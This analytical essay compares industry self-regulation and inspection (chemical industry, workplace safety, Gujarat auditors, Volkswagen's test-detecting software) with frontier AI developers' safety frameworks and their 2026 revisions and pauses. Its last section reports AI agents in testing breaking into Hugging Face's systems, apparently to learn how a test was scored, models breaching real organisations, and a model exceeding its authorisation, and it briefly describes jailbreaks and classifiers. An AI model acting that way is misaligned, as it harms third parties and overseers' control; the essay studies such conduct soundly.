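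Later evaluations do not support that. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Some companies may also have improved before 2005 because they knew the auditors were coming, as English units waiting to join Matching Michigan may have done.

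The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, audits confirm that companies have implemented the programme's requirements. A plant might pass such an audit and still emit as much as before, which would be means–ends decoupling.

The programme still exists. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and that certain emissions and injury rates fell. Without figures for similar non-members, these falls are as ambiguous as those in the 1990s.

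### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Companies sometimes keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the American Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which ones kept such promises. A facility was more likely to follow through when regulators kept it and its competitors under heavy surveillance, and also when the facility had made its promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

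Surveillance helped, but threats did not. Frequent inspection makes it risky for a company to promise something and then do nothing, and inspecting its competitors as well reassures it that they are not saving money by cheating. A direct threat gives a company a reason to promise whatever will make the threat go away, whether or not it intends to act. Selection could also explain some of the difference, since regulators probably threaten the companies they already distrust.

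Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. The same problem arose at the nuclear plants Marcus studied, where those that most needed a safety group used it least. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on the better motives of some organisations but cannot replace enforcement. On that view, early Responsible Care had poor prospects, because it had no inspectors of its own and a disproportionate number of its members were heavy polluters.

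### Whose standard it was

The CMA, which is not itself a chemical company, wrote the Responsible Care code. For a member that had no part in the drafting, the code was as much an externally imposed standard as a government rule would have been. Responsible Care therefore does not prove that standards fail even when organisations write their own.

The association and its members also had different interests. King and Lenox observe that the CMA acted because of damage to the industry's reputation, not damage to air and water. A trade association can repair a reputation by persuading the public as well as by reducing pollution. A large company such as Du Pont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it might gain from the code even if others shirked. A small, little-known manufacturer could benefit from the improved reputation without paying for cleaner equipment. The utilities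 that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations faced a similar temptation, but they also faced inspectors and a government regulator that could shut a plant.

None of the pollution studies measured whether plant managers thought they had a pollution problem. The closest evidence is a study of 16 facilities by Nash and Howard (1995), cited by King and Lenox, which found that Responsible Care most influenced companies that already had some environmental programme. Matching Michigan similarly helped intensive care units whose leaders were already trying to reduce infections. Sixteen facilities are too few to establish the pattern, however. A proper test would have to distinguish plants whose own staff had identified a problem from those that had merely inherited the code from head office, and trade association membership does not show which are which.

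## Unwilling firms under inspection: California workplaces, Gujarat factories and Volkswagen

Responsible Care relied on chemical companies to police themselves and for years did not require outside checks. A government can send inspectors to an unwilling firm, and can fine it or close it down. The evidence on the effects of inspection is better than the evidence for most of the earlier cases, because a few regulators have chosen some of the firms they inspect at random.

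### Random inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. These workplaces have more injuries than others, so comparing the two groups can make inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so comparing a workplace before and after a visit can overstate the benefit.

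From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 control firms. Each control firm had a single site and at least ten employees, was in the same industry and region as the firm it was matched with, and had gone two years without an inspection. Where several firms qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in size.

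The California study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to the House of Representatives that inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so a visit can raise the recorded number of injuries while making the workplace safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few of them for poor records.

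Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the controls. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms, which convert to reductions of about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and 8 to 40 per cent for costs, so the benefit could be small or large. The benefit lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

They also checked whether inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, against 5.6 per cent of the controls. Employment at inspected firms was 2.7 per cent higher than the comparison predicted, and sales were 0.2 per cent higher, but chance could explain both differences. The confidence interval for employment includes losses of only up to about half a per cent. The interval for sales ranges from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so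 inspections could have reduced sales substantially without the study detecting it.

Levine told Congress that the study had the "gold standard" design of a clinical trial. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the same paper, rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been entered in Cal/OSHA's random draw but not picked, so they had to construct a control group. That group may have included firms that Cal/OSHA had picked but its inspectors had decided not to visit. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

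### A larger lottery

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme, and this time knew which workplaces had entered the draw for inspection but not been selected. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Among those that OSHA actually inspected, injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 4 per cent over about four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7 times in 100.

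The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates the effect at 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period accounts for some of the difference. The lower estimate also does not adjust for the 24 per cent of control workplaces that OSHA inspected anyway within three years, which would hide part of the benefit. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one.

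Reviews that pool many studies give a bigger effect. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that inspected workplaces have a 25 per cent lower risk of injury, with a confidence interval from 3 to 43 per cent. But *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of the field, shows that most research on inspections does not use random assignment. The lotteries do, so they deserve more weight, and they suggest a reduction of between 4 and 10 per cent.

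These employers may not have been very unwilling. Levine estimated that a random inspection in California saved the employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. If so, many firms had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves, probably because nobody there had noticed the problem. An inspector who orders such a firm to guard a saw also shows it a problem it has its own reason to fix. But the estimate is shaky because it assumes that every dollar of compensation brings two to five dollars of indirect costs, a ratio taken from a survey of business executives.

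Penalties seem to matter too. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report that inspections that led to penalties prevented injuries at smaller workplaces, especially non-union ones with fewer than a hundred workers, but not at those with more than 250. One explanation they consider is that employers correct cited violations to avoid a much larger fine for leaving them uncorrected. Moderate fines do not appear to ruin firms. In *Heterogeneous Enforcement*, a working paper on surprise OSHA inspections, plants with fines below $100 per worker went on to employ about 5 per cent more people than unfined plants, while plants with higher fines employed about 1 per cent fewer. But inspectors do not fine plants at random, so the plants may have differed to begin with.

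### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Preventing an injury saves a factory owner money, but cleaning waste water before it enters a river costs the owner money and mostly benefits people downstream. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat was responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the more polluting ones to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid.

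*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to one who would not. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Auditors were not allowed to serve a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports, but the regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator was not following them up.

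With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
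- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table, calculated from the researchers' estimates, shows how many readings were within the legal limit.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
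|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to independent rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of all readings as within the limit, or roughly two-thirds of those that should have failed. Their figures for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were especially implausible. They put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found 19 per cent. A reading slightly below the limit passes without attracting attention, and inventing one is cheaper than measuring.

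The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Every plant in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

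### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1 per cent reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers had reason to think these readings were genuine, because the same plants had been among the worst polluters before.

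The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, about a fifth of the total, which polluted less but still exceeded the limit.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern well. It could send a warning letter, issue a formal citation, threaten closure or have a plant's electricity cut off. Closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10 per cent of its actions for readings up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70 per cent for readings above ten times the limit. An accurate report therefore put an extreme polluter at risk of being shut down, whereas a moderate polluter usually risked only a letter or citation.

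In a second experiment, run alongside the first, Duflo and colleagues tested whether a regulator that lacked information could raise compliance through more frequent inspections instead of better audits. They doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

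The extra visits often went to plants that the regulator had little reason to punish. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues similarly estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting where it would do the most good.

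Both results count against part of Marcus's advice about nuclear plants. He feared that closer regulation would keep the worst performers complying only with the letter of the rules, but in Gujarat the regulator seems to have achieved the most by paying close attention to the worst polluters. The difference may be that an inspector can test waste water directly, whereas the nuclear regulator was trying to change how managers listened to safety engineers, which is harder to measure.

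### A test that software could recognise

Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters for the day and switch them off afterwards. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to control emissions fully during tests but not on the road.

From the late 2000s, American law limited new diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile throughout their lives. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. To check compliance, a laboratory ran a car on rollers through a fixed, published schedule of speeds, during which the steering wheel hardly moved.

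Volkswagen staff realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the coming emissions limit and attract enough customers, according to the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. Stronger exhaust controls would have used more fuel, required more frequent refills of a cleaning fluid or worn parts out faster. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the emissions test from the car's speed, running time, air pressure and steering. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in its September 2015 notice of violation that nitrogen oxide emissions on the road were 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

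The cars were certified and met the limit in laboratory tests, so adoption was complete and practice looked perfect to anyone who relied on those tests, but the harm continued on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and paid West Virginia University to measure them on the road. Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three cars. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was generally at or below the limit on the road, so it was technically possible to meet the standard.

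Volkswagen blamed its cars' high emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California had refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. The regulators had been asking for explanations for about 16 months, but their refusal immediately threatened Volkswagen's sales.

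In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, most of it on buying back or repairing cars and compensating owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to three crimes and paid another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A federal court sent two of its employees to prison.

The prospect of a large fine had not deterred Volkswagen. The law already allowed a civil penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. But engineers who expect never to be caught have little reason to worry about a fine of any size. The penalties in an earlier case had also been mild. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled similar accusations by agreeing to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties and produce cleaner engines.

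### Taking the test onto the road

The European Union lowered its laboratory limit for diesel cars from 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco and colleagues, 2014) found that 15 diesels measured on the road emitted about seven times the 2014 limit on average. Few makers needed software as elaborate as Volkswagen's. Many designed emission controls that weakened outside a range of temperatures that included the laboratory's, and they argued for years that European law permitted this to protect the engine.

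From September 2017, new models also had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads with instruments attached, and from September 2019 so did every new car. Officials had started planning the road test before the Volkswagen scandal. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams. Franco and colleagues' average was seven times the laboratory limit, or about 560 milligrams, so a typical diesel would have had to cut its road emissions by 70 per cent to meet even this looser limit.

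The TRUE Initiative, a partnership that measures the exhaust of passing cars in European cities, has found that diesels approved under the road test emit much less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones approved to the same 80-milligram limit. The laboratory limit did not change, so it cannot explain the difference. Carmakers were also under pressure from courts, city driving bans and wary buyers, so the road test may not account for all of the improvement. The test applies only within set ranges of temperature and driving style, and European Commission researchers have found that some cars emit considerably more outside them.

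Europe's system also shared a weakness with Gujarat's. Carmakers could choose which country's authority approved a car, and they paid the technical service that carried out or witnessed the tests. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

Both cases suggest that a firm that does not want the result will put its effort into whatever the regulator measures and penalises. Gujarat's factories bought favourable readings while they controlled the auditor, and Volkswagen's engineers tuned their cars to a test whose pattern they knew. When independent auditors or a less predictable test made those methods riskier, polluting less was often the cheapest way to get an acceptable reading. But moderate polluters in Gujarat did not cut their pollution even when it was measured accurately, because they had little to fear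 from the reading.

California's workplaces fit this account less well. Inspectors there looked for hazards and did not set a limit on injuries, yet injuries fell. Employers bear part of the cost of an injury, so they had a reason to make repairs that worked. A regulator can rely on a cruder measure when the firm benefits from the actual result.

### Whether enforcement destroys goodwill

Monitoring and fines may also damage the motives of people who would have behaved well without them, an effect economists call crowding out. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave the best-known demonstration in *A Fine Is a Price*, a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and kept a teacher waiting. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for being more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose, eventually to almost twice its earlier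 level, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt some obligation to the teacher, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. A factory manager might similarly come to treat a small pollution fine as the price of polluting. Parents kept coming late after the fine ended, which is more worrying for a regulator because withdrawing a badly designed penalty may not restore the goodwill it replaced.

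The experiment is weaker evidence about large penalties, because few parents would have been late if the charge had been 1,000 shekels. The parents were also individuals who saw the teacher they were inconveniencing every day, whereas Volkswagen's engineers never met the people who breathed the exhaust. The closest evidence on regulated companies is Short and Toffel's finding that explicit threats were associated with broken promises and surveillance with kept ones. In the random inspection studies, any resentment that inspectors caused did not cancel the average fall in injuries, though the average could still hide some well-meaning employers who became less careful.

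### From persuasion to punishment

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to keep goodwill without depending on it. They draw enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. When the firm begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

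Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing every firm wastes money and antagonises those that would have listened to persuasion, but that relying on persuasion alone lets the others cheat. Firms take persuasion more seriously if they know that penalties will follow if it fails. The regulator does not have to guess a firm's motives in advance, because it can choose its next step based on how the firm responds.

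*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) compared Australian nursing homes according to how their inspectors handled violations. Compliance later improved where inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect. It did not improve where they humiliated managers or tolerated violations. This supports the idea that inspectors can be both firm and respectful. But the study was not an experiment, and it tested inspectors' manner more than the full escalation from persuasion to punishment.

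Evidence for cooperation without the upper levels is weaker. OSHA runs a Voluntary Protection Program for employers with good safety systems. Its members have injury rates far below the average for their industries, but Levine told Congress that a below-average rate is a condition of joining and staying. Suppose that 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms can join, so the programme will appear to have made them safer.

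Gujarat's letters, citations, closure warnings and disconnections resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the regulator chose among them largely by how much a plant was polluting. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the regulator escalate if a plant polluting at twice the limit ignored its letters. The experiment did not test that, but it does show that such plants had little reason to clean up when the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme cases.

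A regulator also has to know whether persuasion has worked. Volkswagen appeared to be cooperating when it offered a recall in 2014, and a regulator following the pyramid might have moved down to a milder level of enforcement. California's officials tested the recalled cars again and discovered that the company was not cooperating.

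## Frontier AI developers' own safety frameworks

The first limits on the most capable AI models came from the companies that train them, whereas governments set the emissions limits that Gujarat's factories and Volkswagen evaded. Each AI company chose which dangers to look for, how to test for them and what to do if a test went badly. It also judged whether it had kept its own rules.

### How a framework handles one risk

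*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety framework as a developer's plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. The developer typically names a dangerous ability, explains how it will test models for it, and lists the protections it will need if a model has that ability.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

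Testing for that ability is harder than defining it. In a post explaining its February 2026 policy change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that answers biology questions well may still give an amateur little help in a laboratory. The company supported a large laboratory trial to gather more evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

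A model at this threshold needs protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material, though trusted users can get exemptions. Staff and paid outsiders search for "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get past the protections. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without any classifier.

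Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft a report. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to strengthen its governance. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report.

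Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from that month, evaluators had found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

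That was a cautious decision, and the classifiers are evidence that the developer put its framework into practice as well as adopting it. The safeguards' effect on attacks is much harder to observe, because such attacks would be very rare even without them. Buhl and colleagues point out that to show a system is safe, a developer has to justify its framework, including the choice of thresholds, as well as show that it followed the framework. Without that justification, even full compliance could be means–ends decoupling.

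### From one policy to a common practice

Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Anthropic adopted its policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing frameworks before the next summit in 2025. Buhl and colleagues reported later in 2024 that only four companies had done so. Williams and Freund put the number at 12 by early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

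Publishing a framework leaves open who checks it. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that frontier developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. He recommended a team of auditors who report to the board instead of senior management, much as the safety engineers at American nuclear plants reported to someone with no role in producing power. He also warned that senior managers can capture such a team.

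Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Under its policy, the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar job, and researchers found no detectable effect on emissions.

### What the policy changed at Anthropic

Karnofsky gives the most detailed inside account of how a framework affects a company. He works at the company and designed its current policy, so he is not neutral, but he reports failures as well as successes.

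Karnofsky's best example of success is protection against jailbreaks. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and with partners that offer Claude on their own platforms. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. He thinks that without a public commitment, some of them would have made the work a priority and others would not, leaving the protection weak. But he is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort.

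Security went less well. Some staff believed ASL-3 required that even a skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, while others had a less demanding standard in mind. Karnofsky considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time available. He also worries that a few prominent measures drew attention away from ordinary security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

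In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. It reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal one. This reasoning may well be sound, but a company that can amend a standard just before having to meet it can comply without improving safety.

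An earlier revision raises the same difficulty. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Its new policy lengthened the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. The three-day delay was trivial and the company volunteered the information, but an outsider would have struggled to discover either lapse.

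### When the pledge became expensive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy and dropped the pledge.

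| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Expected of Anthropic at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards | Firm commitment to delay only for the most capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
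| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models or safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, plus a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that it had not yet faced a choice between keeping the pledge and falling behind.

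Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. A RAND report calls the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic.

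Karnofsky's third reason is the most directly relevant to imposed standards. Anthropic's own policy would require it to stop or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and the people judging the evidence knew this. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the thresholds, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

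Anthropic's thresholds left a lot of room for judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of them, the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Critics judged the change more harshly. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the news broke on the same day as reports that the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. The timing is weak evidence that the two are connected, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Competition is a better supported explanation, given by both CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) and Anthropic's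 own executives.

An organisation that writes its own safety standard also decides which problems the standard leaves out. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to how Anthropic defined the problem. She says the company had always focused on possible catastrophes at the expense of harm from existing chatbots, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Criminals had already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

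Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how binding its earlier commitments were. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that people easily came to believe the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer would delay its work "if needed" until protections were ready. The commenter thought it odd to read this as applying only if other companies delayed too.

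Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company will not follow. On that view, the old pledge would have led to decoupling, and Anthropic avoided this by weakening its policy to match its likely practice. But even an unreliable pledge can influence a company. Breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic and might have alarmed the public, whereas few people will react to a long report that admits a high risk and explains why the company is going ahead. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

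The remaining thresholds have continued to change. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. The company argues that progress would then continue at its old pace. It publishes every revision, so outsiders can see the changes, but they have little means of judging whether a new definition is better or only more convenient for the company.

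### The pauses of 2026

In defending the new policy, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier AI company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy. Within seven months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal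 the answers.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during its own tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

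In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping most work in which its most capable models could use software tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer, while OpenAI's own report linked it to a new incident on 20 September. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

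Public exposure probably explains much of the first pause. The victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have handled it quietly. Fear of regulation is also a plausible reason. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had suspended foreigners' access to two Claude models over national security concerns and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic less than two weeks before the attack, so both companies knew that it could interfere with their products.

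The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of internal diagnosis, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests of a model it had not released. But OpenAI made the decision after two months of bad publicity. Concern for safety, embarrassment and fear of regulators all favoured the same action, so they are almost impossible to separate. A clearer test would be a costly pause over a fault that only insiders knew about, at a time when nobody was watching the company, but outsiders would seldom hear of one.

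The pauses do not clearly refute Karnofsky's prediction either, because they were short or partial and followed incidents, not the crossing of a threshold. OpenAI did announce on 1 September that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under its framework. This suggests that a company can admit to crossing a serious threshold despite the pressure Karnofsky describes. However, OpenAI still began offering the model to selected customers two days later, though it restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

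### Disagreement inside and between companies

Speaking of what a developer believes or wants is a simplification. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of AI. Headlines on CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* include another senior Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

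Company leaders also disagree about whether to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Amodei's appeal is consistent with his company's change of policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that he and the head of Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

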